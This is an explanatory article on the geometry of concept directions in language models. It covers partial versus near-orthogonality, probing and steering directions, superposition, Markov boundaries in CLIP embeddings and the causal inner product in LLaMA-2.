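# Partial orthogonality of concept directions in language models and how models combine concepts

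## Concept directions, overlap and the two meanings of partial orthogonality

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Internally it works on vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers, usually several thousand long. Many concepts, such as whether a text is in French or whether a review is favourable, correspond to particular directions in the space of these vectors. When a text involves several concepts, their directions add up in a single vector, and the angles between them affect how easily anyone can tell the concepts apart again. Perpendicular (or orthogonal) directions do not interfere with each other. Few pairs are exactly perpendicular, but many come close, and some pairs that clearly overlap become perpendicular once one subtracts a third concept that both share. Partial orthogonality strictly means this last relation, but the term is also used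 loosely for pairs that are merely close to perpendicular.

### From text to vectors

Almost all current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of similar layers. Before the first layer, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each one with a number from a fixed vocabulary. The number is used only to look up a row in a learned table, and that row is the token's starting vector. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (Svozil, 2026) points out that token 7193 is no closer in meaning to token 7194 than to token 20.

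From then on the model keeps one running vector at each token position, which researchers call the residual stream. Every layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back in, so the vector after any layer is the starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. Part of each layer brings in information from other positions, so "bank" in "river bank" and "bank" in "central bank" start with the same row of the table but end up with different vectors.

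The residual stream is a sum by construction. The linear representation hypothesis is the further claim that this sum splits into meaningful parts. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write a model's vector as x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where each W is the fixed direction of one "feature" (roughly, a concept) and each x is how strongly that feature is present. The best-known evidence is older and comes from word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen".

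In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) separate a strong version of the hypothesis, on which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak one, on which some are. The strong version has counterexamples. For instance, language models represent the days of the week as a circle, which needs two dimensions. The weak version has plenty of support but is almost impossible to refute, since any feature that turns out not to be a direction can be counted among those it doesn't cover. Results also depend on the test. GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, scored 75% on one collection of analogies and under 30% on a larger one. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim tied to a specific model, layer, concept and dataset, which seems right.

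The term "linear representation" is also ambiguous. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, found that it has three meanings. The first is that the words in pairs such as "man"/"woman" and "king"/"queen" all differ by roughly the same vector. The second is that a linear formula can measure the concept from the model's state. The third is that adding a vector to that state can change the concept in the output. A direction that works well for one of these purposes can work badly for another.

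### Angles, residuals and two kinds of orthogonality

The inner product of two vectors is what you get by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results. Divide it by the lengths of both vectors and you have the cosine of the angle between them: 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular, −1 for opposite. (This is the ordinary inner product. Others exist, and Park and colleagues show that a change of coordinates can alter the cosines while leaving the model's predictions untouched.)

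The projection of a vector a onto a direction c of length 1 is the part of a that lies along c. It equals the inner product of a and c, times c. Subtracting the projection from a leaves the residual vector, which is perpendicular to c. Subtracting the projection of a onto the span of several concept directions removes all of those concepts at once. The span is the set of all vectors that scaling and adding those directions can produce.

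*Uncovering Meanings of Embeddings via Partial Orthogonality* (Jiang, Aragam and Veitch, 2023) defines two vectors as partially orthogonal given a set of vectors C if their residuals, after projection onto the span of C, have an inner product of exactly zero. For example, "eggplant" and "tomato" are related, but perhaps only because both are vegetables. Suppose a toy space has three coordinates, for vegetable, purple and red. Eggplant is (1, 1, 0) and tomato is (1, 0, 1). Their inner product is 1 and each has length √2, so their cosine is 0.5, a sizeable overlap. Removing the vegetable direction leaves (0, 1, 0) for eggplant and (0, 0, 1) for tomato, which are perpendicular. Partial orthogonality is the geometric counterpart of partial correlation in statistics, and it obeys most of the formal axioms of conditional independence.

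In the looser sense, "partially orthogonal" means that the plain cosine is small but not zero, with no third concept involved. Most authors use other terms for this, such as "almost orthogonal" (Elhage and colleagues) or "quasi-orthogonal" (Svozil). "Near-orthogonality" is a good plain name, and using it reserves "partial orthogonality" for the definition with a set C.

Orthogonality and partial orthogonality do not imply each other. Eggplant and tomato are partially orthogonal given vegetable, but far from orthogonal without it. Conversely, removing the wrong direction can make orthogonal vectors dependent. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, but removing the direction (1, 1) leaves residuals of (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), which point in opposite directions, with a cosine of −1. Similarly, two dice rolls are independent, but once you know their total, a higher number on one means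 a lower number on the other.

### Adding two concepts and separating them again

Suppose two concepts have directions u and v, each of length 1, with a cosine of 0.3 between them. When both concepts are fully present, the model's vector is h = u + v. We can try to measure how much of the first concept h contains by taking the inner product of h with u. This gives 1 from u itself and another 0.3 from v, for a total of 1.3 instead of 1. The inner product of h with v is also 1.3. If only the first concept were present, the two measurements would be 1 and 0.3, so the second concept would seem weakly present even though it was absent. This contribution of one active concept to the measurement of another is usually called interference.

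The error is entirely predictable, though, so one can undo it. Put the inner products of the two directions into a 2-by-2 matrix G, with rows (1, 0.3) and (0.3, 1). The two readings are G times the true amounts, and multiplying them by the inverse of G gives the true amounts back. That inverse is the matrix with rows (1, −0.3) and (−0.3, 1), divided by 0.91. For the first concept:

(1.3 − 0.3 × 1.3) / 0.91 = 0.91 / 0.91 = 1

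The answer is exactly 1, despite the overlap.

For the first concept, applying the inverse amounts to taking the inner product of h with (u − 0.3v)/0.91, where u − 0.3v is the residual of u after removing its projection onto v. The concept is written into h along u but read out along this residual direction, which is tilted about 17 degrees from u, away from v. Overlap harms a naive read-out that uses u for both writing and reading, but it does not harm this one.

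The corrected read-out vector is about 5% longer than u, so it amplifies any noise in h by about 5%. This effect is small, but it grows steeply as directions get closer. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) measured a cosine of 0.943 in the model Qwen3-8B between the direction for warmth (as against coldness) and the one for empathy (as against indifference). Separating that pair by the same method would triple the noise. *Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that exact recovery is possible in principle even from very similar directions, but that the guarantee assumes a vector without noise, which is unlikely to hold in a working model.

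Write and read-out directions can also be much more than 17 degrees apart. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves that the two can be almost perpendicular for the same concept. For example, let n be a direction perpendicular to u along which the model's vectors never vary. Then u + 10n reads the concept exactly as well as u does, up to a constant, yet its cosine with u is only about 0.1. The two can't be almost perpendicular if both must have a length near 1. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, go further and argue that the two are different kinds of mathematical object, which respond differently to a change of coordinates, so a cosine between them means little until the inner product is justified.

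### Two ways to find a direction

In the example u and v were given, but in a real model researchers have to estimate them, usually from texts labelled as having or lacking the concept.

One method is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier. Training searches for a vector w whose inner product with h is high for texts that have the concept and low for texts that lack it, and w then serves as a read-out direction. The other method, difference of means, averages h over each group of texts and subtracts one average from the other. Scherbakov and colleagues used this method on 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts. They had language models write 1,000 stories for each side of each pair, with the premise and genre held the same.

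The two methods give different answers even on ideal data, as the example with u and v shows. Suppose the second concept occurs independently of the first. It then appears equally often in both groups and cancels in the subtraction, so the difference of means points along u. The best separator tilts away from v, towards u − 0.3v, because variation along v adds noise to scores along u. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, describe this tilt for logistic regression, the most common kind of probe. Fisher's discriminant, the standard formula for the separating direction, multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of the covariance matrix within the groups. This gives less weight to directions that vary for unrelated reasons.

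In practice, the tilt hardly matters for reading a concept, but it sometimes matters a great deal for changing one. Marks and Tegmark computed both kinds of direction from true and false statements about cities, then added them to the model's state while it judged statements about Spanish vocabulary. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model treats a false statement as confidently true. In LLaMA-2-13B, the logistic probe scored 0.13 and the difference of means scored 0.77, although the two classified about equally well. In the larger 70B model, the scores were almost equal (0.55 and 0.58), so the effect depends on the model.

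Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested the point more systematically. They built a continuous range of directions from the covariance-adjusted discriminant to the difference of means. For each direction, they measured how well it detects a concept and how well it works as a steering vector, which is added to the model's state to change its behaviour. They held the side effects on unrelated text fixed, so that no direction could score better just because it was applied more strongly. Across three models, and for both truthfulness and sentiment, steering favoured directions nearer the difference of means than detection did in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. The exact best steering direction was less stable, and for sentiment it sometimes lay between the two ends of the range.

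Different methods can find nearly orthogonal directions for the same concept. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* compares probe directions for several human values in Llama-3.1-8B with contrast directions for the same values. The average absolute cosine stayed between 0.025 and 0.037 from layer 8 to layer 28, no higher than chance. Neither vector can therefore be treated as the only direction for a value, and a cosine near zero between two vectors doesn't show that their concepts are unrelated.

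The difference of means can make concept directions appear to overlap when the concepts are correlated in the data. Suppose two concepts have perpendicular directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each is present in half the texts. The second concept appears in 80% of the texts that have the first, but in only 20% of those that don't. The difference of means is then (1, 0.6) for the first concept and (0.6, 1) for the second. These estimates have a cosine of 0.88, although the true directions do not overlap. A measured overlap may therefore come from the sample of texts rather than from the model. *ConceptBasis* (2026), which studies models that handle images and text together, proposes estimating all the concepts jointly by regression, so that each direction reflects one concept with the others held constant.

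Good detection is also limited evidence that a vector represents its concept accurately. With only eight stories on each side, the vectors in Scherbakov and colleagues' study already sorted new stories well, yet two vectors for the same concept from separate sets of eight stories had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 500 stories on each side, the cosine rose above 0.99. A vector may also be tracking vocabulary. For mathematical concepts, *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) reports that concept vectors rank a text on the concept above another text 72 to 79% of the time, compared with 98% for plain word statistics. However, when Scherbakov and colleagues replaced the words most indicative of the concept in their stories with bland nouns and recomputed ten directions, eight kept a cosine of 0.94 or more with the original, which suggests that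 those eight depend little on the replaced words.

### Room for many directions

A space of d dimensions has room for at most d mutually perpendicular directions, and a model presumably deals with far more concepts than that. But if a small fixed overlap is allowed, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with d. Even directions chosen at random are usually close to perpendicular when d is large. If the first axis is placed along a fixed direction, the overlap between that direction and a random unit vector is the vector's first coordinate. The squares of the vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each square averages 1/d, and the typical size of the overlap is 1/√d. With 4,096 dimensions, a common width for a mid-sized model, that is 1/64, or about 0.016, which corresponds to an angle of roughly 89 degrees.

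Elhage and colleagues gave the name superposition to storing more features than there are dimensions. In one experiment, they trained a small network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network represented all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon have a cosine of 0.31, and the other pairs have a cosine of −0.81. If one feature is active, its own reading is 1 and its neighbours' readings are 0.31, and a later step that sets low values to zero can remove the false readings. They are harder to remove when several features are active at once, so the arrangement is useful only when features are rare. Interference can even help when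 the overlapping concepts tend to occur together.

Formally, the representation is in superposition if WᵀW has no inverse, where the columns of the matrix W are the feature directions. WᵀW contains all the inner products of these directions, and in the earlier two-concept example it is the matrix G. Two directions in a plane with a cosine of 0.3 overlap but are not in superposition, so inverting G separates them. Five directions in a plane are in superposition, and no linear read-out can recover all five amounts in every case. Recovery then relies on only a few features being active. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much of this carries over from toy networks to large ones.

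Small cosines are also common in high-dimensional spaces, so a cosine of 0.02 between two concept directions is almost no evidence about how the concepts are related. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that some published orthogonality results are trivially true in such spaces. In simulations described in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024), models with enough dimensions learned nearly perpendicular directions even for concepts that depended on each other.

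Overlaps much larger than chance are the informative ones, and real models have many of them. The warmth direction in Qwen3-8B has a median cosine of 0.163 with the other 1,035 that Scherbakov and colleagues extracted, about ten times the typical size for random vectors. Much of the variation among the 1,036 directions lies along a few common axes. The largest, which runs from bad to good, accounts for about 24% of it. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) found that starting vectors also tend to overlap, with most cosines between token vectors above zero in almost all the models it examined. A common axis like the one from bad to good is a natural candidate for the set C, since two concepts may overlap mainly because both are good things. This is a guess until someone removes the axis and measures the remaining overlap.

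### Existence, prediction and use

The first step with any particular model is to check whether its concept directions have the claimed geometry. This requires carefully estimated directions, a comparison with random vectors and, if the claim is about partial orthogonality, a stated set C.

If models make more mistakes on pairs of concepts with large overlaps than on well-separated pairs, the angles between the concept directions are useful for predicting errors, but the overlap may not cause the mistakes. Rarity in the training text, for example, might cause both.

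A probe can score very well on information that no later layer uses, so testing whether the model uses the geometry to compute its output requires an intervention. This means changing the vector along one direction, leaving the rest alone, and checking that the output changes only in the way the concept predicts. Lee and colleagues distinguish between forming a representation and using it, and they criticize the literature for often conflating the two.

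## Word embeddings in CLIP after a shared concept is removed

Jiang and colleagues used partial orthogonality to study when word meanings are independent given other words. For example, "eggplant" and "tomato" seem independent given "vegetable", and if "purple" is also given, perhaps no other word adds anything to our idea of an eggplant. This kind of independence is hard to define precisely because the usual definitions of "independent" and "given" come from probability theory, and it is unclear what the random events would be for meanings.

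### Rules for independence

Their solution was to leave semantic independence undefined and require only that it follow certain rules, or axioms, which mathematicians had already worked out for other kinds of independence. The axioms concern statements of the form "A is independent of B given C", where A, B and C can be sets of random variables, vectors or words. Four of them are basic, and C stays in the background of each:

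- Symmetry: if A is independent of B, then B is independent of A.
- Decomposition: if A is independent of B and D taken together, it is independent of each of them alone.
- Weak union: if A is independent of B and D taken together, it is still independent of B once D is known.
- Contraction: if A is independent of B, and also of D once B is known, then it is independent of B and D taken together.

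Two further axioms hold only for some kinds of independence. Intersection means that if A is independent of B once D is known, and of D once B is known, then A is independent of both together. Probabilistic independence can violate this when B and D carry the same information. For example, once you know the temperature in Celsius, the Fahrenheit reading adds nothing to your forecast of ice cream sales, and vice versa, but sales do depend on temperature. Composition means that if A is independent of B and of D separately, it is independent of them together. Probabilistic independence can violate this too. Whether two fair coin tosses match is independent of each toss, but the two tosses together determine whether they match.

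Partial orthogonality satisfies the four basic axioms. It also satisfies composition, because a vector perpendicular to two others is perpendicular to every combination of them. Intersection holds only if the vectors are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others.

The axioms can rule out a definition of semantic independence, but many definitions satisfy them, including some unrelated to meaning. For example, two words in any graph over the vocabulary, even a random one, could be called independent given C if every path between them runs through C. This relation satisfies all six axioms, so the case for partial orthogonality has to come from experiments.

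Partial orthogonality requires the residuals of two vectors a and b to be perpendicular. If the set C contains a single vector c, the cosine between these residuals is

(cos(a,b) − cos(a,c) · cos(b,c)) / √((1 − cos²(a,c)) · (1 − cos²(b,c))).

This is the textbook formula for partial correlation, with cosines in place of correlations. For example, children with bigger feet know more words, but mostly because they are older. A statistician would predict both foot size and vocabulary from age, subtract the predictions and correlate what remains. Projecting a vector onto c corresponds to predicting from age. Two words are partially orthogonal given c exactly when their cosine equals the product of their cosines with c. If two vegetables each have a cosine of 0.8 with "vegetable", they are partially orthogonal given "vegetable" only if their cosine with each other is 0.64.

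### Removing a category word

Jiang and colleagues took their word vectors from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. CLIP has one network for images and one for text, and both turn their inputs into vectors, usually called embeddings, in a common space. For each batch of N images with their captions, training raises the cosine similarity of the N matching pairs and lowers it for the other N² − N pairs (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022, *Mind the Gap*). The text network is a transformer. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the original CLIP paper, explains that the network takes the top layer's output at the final position, where a special token marks the end of the text, and maps it linearly into the common space.

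Jiang and colleagues used the 49,815 words of the Brown corpus, a standard collection of American English texts, and scaled every embedding to length 1. For the first experiment, they chose nine category words and, for each, ten words that fall below it in WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific. They projected out the embedding of one category word at a time and measured how much the average cosine similarity within each group of ten fell. They put these drops on a common scale using the mean and standard deviation of the drops among 10,000 sampled embeddings. On average, the words in a group lost more similarity to each other when their own category word was projected out than when another group's was.

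Unexpectedly, removing "food" also made beverages much less similar to each other. The ten food words all named solid food, but Jiang and colleagues suspect the cause is that one sense of "food" in WordNet includes drinks. If they are right, the embedding of "food" mixes both senses and projecting it out removes both, so a single word is an imprecise stand-in for a concept.

The way people write captions may explain why a category word's embedding contains what its members have in common. Different people might caption the same photograph of a labrador "labrador", "dog" or "animal". The caption "dog" therefore goes with pictures of all breeds, and training pulls its embedding towards the average embedding of those pictures. Nguyen, Ding and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings* for a simplified model in which only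 the text embeddings are trained. They also checked in real CLIP models whether each category word is closer to the words below it in WordNet than to words on other branches. Exceptions were rare in trained text networks and far more common in a network with random weights.

The category experiment is encouraging, but it doesn't fully test the definition. Jiang and colleagues report how far the cosines fell, and a cosine can fall a lot and still be sizeable. The fall was also fairly predictable, because the formula for removing a single word c subtracts the product of the two words' cosines with c, which is largest for words close to c. So the result mostly confirms that category members lie near their category word.

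Almost all CLIP text embeddings point partly in the same direction, whatever their meaning. Liang and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.51 between the embeddings of image captions. Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, describe caption embeddings as a thin shell whose centre is about as far from the origin as the shell is from its own centre, which implies nearly the same average cosine. For concept names in another version of CLIP, *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) gives an average of 0.69. Because of this common component, removing any word's direction from the other embeddings makes them less similar to one another. If three words all have a cosine of 0.51 with one another, removing the direction of one leaves the other two with a cosine of 0.51/1.51, or 0.34, even if the three have nothing in common in meaning. The comparison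 with 10,000 sampled embeddings was therefore essential.

### Which words account for a word

One can also remove several words at once and look for the set that accounts for everything a word shares with the rest of the vocabulary. In statistics, a Markov blanket of a variable is a set of other variables that makes it independent of all the rest, and a Markov boundary is a blanket with no superfluous members. For "eggplant", a plausible set is "vegetable" and "purple". In an illustration from the study, removing these two left "eggplant" with a lower average cosine similarity to a set of test words than removing the alternatives did. For "zebra", the best set was "striped" and "animal".

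The strict definition doesn't work for embeddings, though. The intersection axiom guarantees that a variable has only one Markov boundary, but it holds for vectors only if they are linearly independent. A space of 512 dimensions, the size of the CLIP model that Levi and Gilboa studied, can contain at most 512 linearly independent vectors, and the vocabulary has nearly 50,000 words. For example, if the target is (2, 1) and the other words are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), any two of those three span the plane. Removing any two of their directions from the target leaves nothing, while removing only one leaves a remainder. Each pair is therefore a Markov boundary, so the target has three.

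Jiang and colleagues prove that all of a word's boundaries give the same projection of it. But if the word is a weighted sum of other words, as it almost certainly is here, every boundary must reproduce it completely. This leaves a residual of zero, which is trivially perpendicular to everything. In a typical arrangement of vectors, reproducing a word takes as many other words as there are dimensions. A boundary for "eggplant" would then contain 512 words, too many to explain it.

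A generalized Markov boundary therefore relaxes the definition. It is a minimal set of words whose removal makes the average cosine between the target's residual and the residuals of all remaining words zero. The relaxed definition uses an average because training adds noise and a small space distorts the relations between many words, so not every small cosine is meaningful.

Checking every subset of 49,814 words is impossible, so they used an approximate search:

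1. Pick a set of words at random (50 in the experiments) and project their span out of the target and out of every other word. Compute the cosine between the target's residual and each of the others.
2. Repeat this with new random sets (ten in total) and add up the cosines for each word.
3. Keep the K words with the highest totals as candidates.
4. Among the subsets of these candidates, choose the one whose removal leaves the lowest average cosine between the target and the rest of the vocabulary.

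They first excluded words with a cosine similarity of 0.9 or more to the target, and words nearly identical to it in meaning according to WordNet, because otherwise a word like "aubergine" might account for "eggplant" on its own.

There is good evidence that projecting out random words helps find related ones. Jiang and colleagues compared the ten words most similar to each target before and after these projections. They scored each pair by Wu–Palmer similarity, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when two words have a close common ancestor in WordNet. For 300 common nouns, the average score rose from 0.343 to 0.422. For 1,000 random words, it rose only from 0.223 to 0.245, with standard errors of 0.006 and 0.007. Wu–Palmer similarity suits nouns best because WordNet's hierarchy is deepest for them, which may explain part of the difference. The projections probably help because 50 random words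 together contain most of what all CLIP text embeddings have in common, and removing it makes more specific similarities easier to detect.

The evidence that small boundaries exist is harder to interpret. Over 1,000 random words, the average leftover cosine was 0.345 with one candidate, 0.128 with three, 0.054 with five, 0.015 with eight and 0.008 with ten. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the boundaries in CLIP are small. However, the common component alone would produce much of this decline. If every pair of words had a cosine of 0.51 and no two words had any special connection, removing k of them would leave a cosine of 0.51/(1 + 0.51k). This is 0.34 for one word, almost exactly the measured value, and 0.08 for ten. (The 0.51 is for captions rather than single words, so the comparison is rough.)

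The measured 0.008 is well below 0.08, but the last step of the search picks the subset with the lowest average. Ten candidates give 1,023 possible subsets, including all those available with five, so a longer list is unlikely to produce a higher average. Running the same search on ten randomly chosen candidates would show how much of the decline is related to meaning.

An average of zero is also a weak condition. Leftover cosines of 0.6 and −0.6 cancel out, so a word can satisfy the relaxed definition and remain strongly related to many others. The relaxed definition only requires the target's residual to be perpendicular to the average of the other residuals, each scaled to length 1, while the strict definition requires it to be perpendicular to the residual of every remaining word.

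In a separate test, Jiang and colleagues asked ChatGPT for 50 common nouns, each with a short description, and turned every description into a single CLIP embedding. They then measured the smallest angle between this embedding and the span of the noun's estimated boundary. The boundaries were closer to the descriptions than the spans of randomly selected words were. For instance, the boundary of "car" was better aligned with the span of "road" and "vehicle" than with that of "sea" and "boat". This is better evidence that the boundaries carry meaning, but random words are a weak baseline because the search picks words that resemble the target, and a description of the target should resemble them too. A comparison with the target's nearest neighbours would be a stricter test.

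### Building vectors from a graph

Jiang and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, constructing vectors to match random variables with known dependencies. They say an embedding preserves independence if, whenever two vectors are partially orthogonal given a set of vectors, their variables are independent given the corresponding set of variables. The embedding is faithful if the converse also holds, so that every conditional independence among the variables appears as partial orthogonality among the vectors.

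The construction begins with a graph in which a missing edge between two variables means that they are independent given all the others. For example, if yesterday's temperature affects tomorrow's only through today's, the graph is a chain with no edge between yesterday and tomorrow. The corresponding matrix has 1s on the diagonal, a small number ε wherever there is an edge, and 0 everywhere else. With ε = −0.5, its rows are (1, −0.5, 0), (−0.5, 1, −0.5) and (0, −0.5, 1), and its inverse has rows (1.5, 1, 0.5), (1, 2, 1) and (0.5, 1, 1.5).

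The last step is to find three vectors whose inner products are the entries of the inverse, using a standard matrix decomposition. The vectors for yesterday and tomorrow then have an inner product of 0.5, so they overlap. Projecting out today subtracts 1 × 1/2, which leaves exactly 0, so the zero in the original matrix corresponds to a partial orthogonality between the vectors. The same method works for any graph and for almost every sufficiently small ε.

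The construction needs as many dimensions as there are variables. In the worst case, a faithful embedding cannot avoid this, because mutually independent variables need mutually perpendicular vectors. Jiang and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem about random projection, which maps the vectors into a smaller space at random. If every variable has a small Markov boundary, removing the boundary's directions in the smaller space still leaves the variable's vector nearly perpendicular to all the others, within a chosen tolerance. The theorem guarantees only these approximate relations.

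The number of dimensions this theorem requires grows with the logarithm of the number of variables, but it also depends on a constant that rises extremely fast with the size of the boundaries. For 50,000 variables, a tolerance of 0.1 and boundaries of one variable each, the formula gives more than 100 million dimensions, while the original construction needs 50,000. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem does not explain how CLIP could fit such a structure into 512 dimensions. It also assumes that the vectors are linearly independent, which CLIP's word embeddings are not.

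*How Causality Bridges the Semantic Gap* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to naming unlabelled variables, such as the signals on a car's internal network. The method first estimates from the measurements which variables cause which. Each labelled variable keeps the text embedding of its name. The method then solves for the other embeddings so that the similarity left after removing a variable's causes matches the dependence left in the data, and a language model turns each solution into words. One unlabelled signal lay on a causal path from vertical acceleration to pitch rate, and the method correctly named it "longitudinal acceleration". With half the names hidden, it did 2.2 times as well on the car signals as the best alternative. Conditional independence can therefore be a useful constraint on text embeddings. But because Zhang and colleagues adjusted the text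 encoder for the task, their results don't show that ordinary embeddings already have this structure.

### CLIP and generative models

CLIP's text network is trained to match captions with images, not to generate text, so its embeddings reflect what helps with matching. The original CLIP paper left training it to predict words as well for future work. A model that predicts the next token may organize its residual stream differently. Even for CLIP, it is unknown whether the text embeddings preserve the structure of the data the model learned from. *Geometric and Algebraic Structures in Foundation Model Representations* (Jiang, 2025), a dissertation that includes the CLIP study, still lists this question as future work.

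The dissertation includes experiments on a generative model, Meta's LLaMA-2. In the vectors that this model uses to score possible next tokens, the directions of different concepts were almost orthogonal. However, this is ordinary near-orthogonality, measured without removing a set C. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* provides a matching theorem for an idealized model of next-token prediction. If two concepts are separated in the dependency graph, the change one makes to the next-token vector is orthogonal to the change the other makes to the vector for the preceding text. *Compositional Structures in Neural Embedding and Interaction Decompositions* (2024) connects geometry to output more directly. It derives conditions on a model's vectors that hold exactly when two parts of the input have separate effects on the relative probabilities of the possible outputs.

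Jiang and colleagues compared CLIP's embeddings with WordNet and with written descriptions. They didn't examine what CLIP does with the embeddings, so their experiments test whether the geometry exists but don't show whether the model uses it. The angles alone can't show whether it does. Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, prove that a classifier's output can depend statistically on a concept even if its weights are perpendicular to the concept's direction. Suppose the weights are (1, 0, 0) and the concept direction is (0, 1, 0). If inputs with a large second coordinate also tend to have a large first one, the score still rises with the concept.

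Teneggi and Sulam therefore test the predictions themselves. One of their tests checks whether a concept still carries information about the prediction once the amounts of all the other concepts are known. The prediction "dog", for example, may depend on "stick" when that concept is considered alone, but not once "tail" and "paws" are taken into account. One could test whether CLIP relies on partial orthogonality by projecting "vegetable" out of its text embeddings and having it label photographs again. If CLIP uses the residuals as the theory suggests, it should still tell eggplants from tomatoes but get worse at telling vegetables from tools.

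## Categories and subcategories in LLaMA-2 and Gemma

At each step, the last layer of a generative language model produces a context vector, which represents the text so far. Every token in the vocabulary also has a learned output vector. The inner product of the context vector and a token's output vector is that token's logit, and the token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit. If "queen" has a logit of 3 and "king" a logit of 2, the model assigns "queen" e (about 2.7) times the probability of "king".

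Training depends on these vectors only through the probabilities, and many different sets of vectors give the same probabilities. For example, doubling the first coordinate of every output vector and halving the first coordinate of every context vector does not change any inner product between an output vector and a context vector. More generally, multiplying the output vectors by any invertible matrix A and the context vectors by the inverse of A's transpose does not change the predictions, but it can greatly change the angles among the output vectors.

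### Choosing an inner product

The ordinary inner product is one of many, since any symmetric positive definite matrix M defines an inner product aᵀMb between vectors a and b. For example, (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45 degrees apart under the ordinary inner product, but if M has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), their inner product is 0 and they are perpendicular. In d dimensions, we can make any set of up to d linearly independent vectors mutually perpendicular by using them as axes of a new coordinate system and taking the ordinary inner product there, so the choice of inner product needs a reason.

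In 2023, Park and colleagues proposed a reason based on meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary without changing the other. Language and gender are an example, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not causally separable, because a word cannot undergo both changes at once. A causal inner product makes the directions of any two causally separable concepts perpendicular.

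Finding one by collecting thousands of concept directions would be impractical, so they added an assumption. If you draw a word at random from the vocabulary and learn that it is French, you learn almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. (In running text this could fail, for instance if French texts were mostly about men, which is why the assumption concerns the vocabulary.) From this they derived a family of candidates, and the simplest is

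⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b,

where γ is the output vector of a random token and Cov(γ) is its covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The derivation leaves d numbers free, and Park and colleagues set them all to 1 for convenience. They had no principle for preferring that choice.

Using this inner product is equivalent to whitening the output vectors and then measuring ordinary angles. Whitening rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. Suppose the output vectors have a standard deviation of 10 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The directions (10, 1) and (10, −1) are nearly parallel, with a cosine of 0.98. Whitening divides the first coordinate by 10, giving (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular.

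The formula also connects read-out and write directions. The difference between the output vectors of "queen" and "king" is a read-out direction for gender, because its inner product with the context vector is the difference between the two words' logits. Multiplying it by Cov(γ)⁻¹ gives a write direction, which steers gender when added to the context vector. This also changes the logit difference for another concept, such as French against English, by the causal inner product of the two concepts. If that product is zero, steering gender doesn't change the logit difference for language.

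### 27 concepts in LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-2-7B, using word pairs for 27 concepts. Twenty-two concepts came from a standard collection of analogies, such as verb forms, plurals, and countries and their capitals. Four were pairs of languages, and one was common against uncommon words. The direction for each concept was the average difference between the output vectors of its word pairs. They then checked whether each pair's difference pointed in the direction computed from the remaining pairs. For every concept except the relation between a thing and one of its parts, the pairs agreed much better than random pairs of words did.

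These directions also worked for reading concepts and steering output. The French-to-Spanish direction separated the context vectors of French and Spanish Wikipedia passages, while the male-to-female direction did not. When Park and colleagues added the write direction for male-to-female to the context vector for "Long live the", "queen" replaced "king" as the most likely next word. In a related test, adding the same direction did not change the choice between "king" and "King".

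Most pairs of concept directions were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product, and most of the larger overlaps were between related concepts, such as two verb forms or two language pairs. LLaMA-2-7B has 4,096 dimensions, so the 27 directions can be linearly independent, and if they are, some inner product makes them all exactly perpendicular. The test is informative only because the covariance used to define the causal inner product was computed from the whole vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and not fitted to the 27 concepts.

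Surprisingly, the ordinary inner product gave somewhat similar results, although an arbitrary one did not. The causal inner product worked better for some concepts. Under the ordinary inner product, the direction for uncommon words overlapped heavily with many concepts it should be separable from, and whitening reduced these overlaps. Whitening also revealed an overlap between English-to-French and French-to-German, which makes sense because both involve French.

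### From directions to vectors

Gender can be represented by pairs of words, but "dog" has no non-animal counterpart to pair it with. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) therefore extended the theory to category membership in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They require that adding the vector for "animal" to the context vector makes animal words more likely without changing their probabilities relative to each other. A vector that also favoured mammals over birds would be a mixture of "animal" and "mammal".

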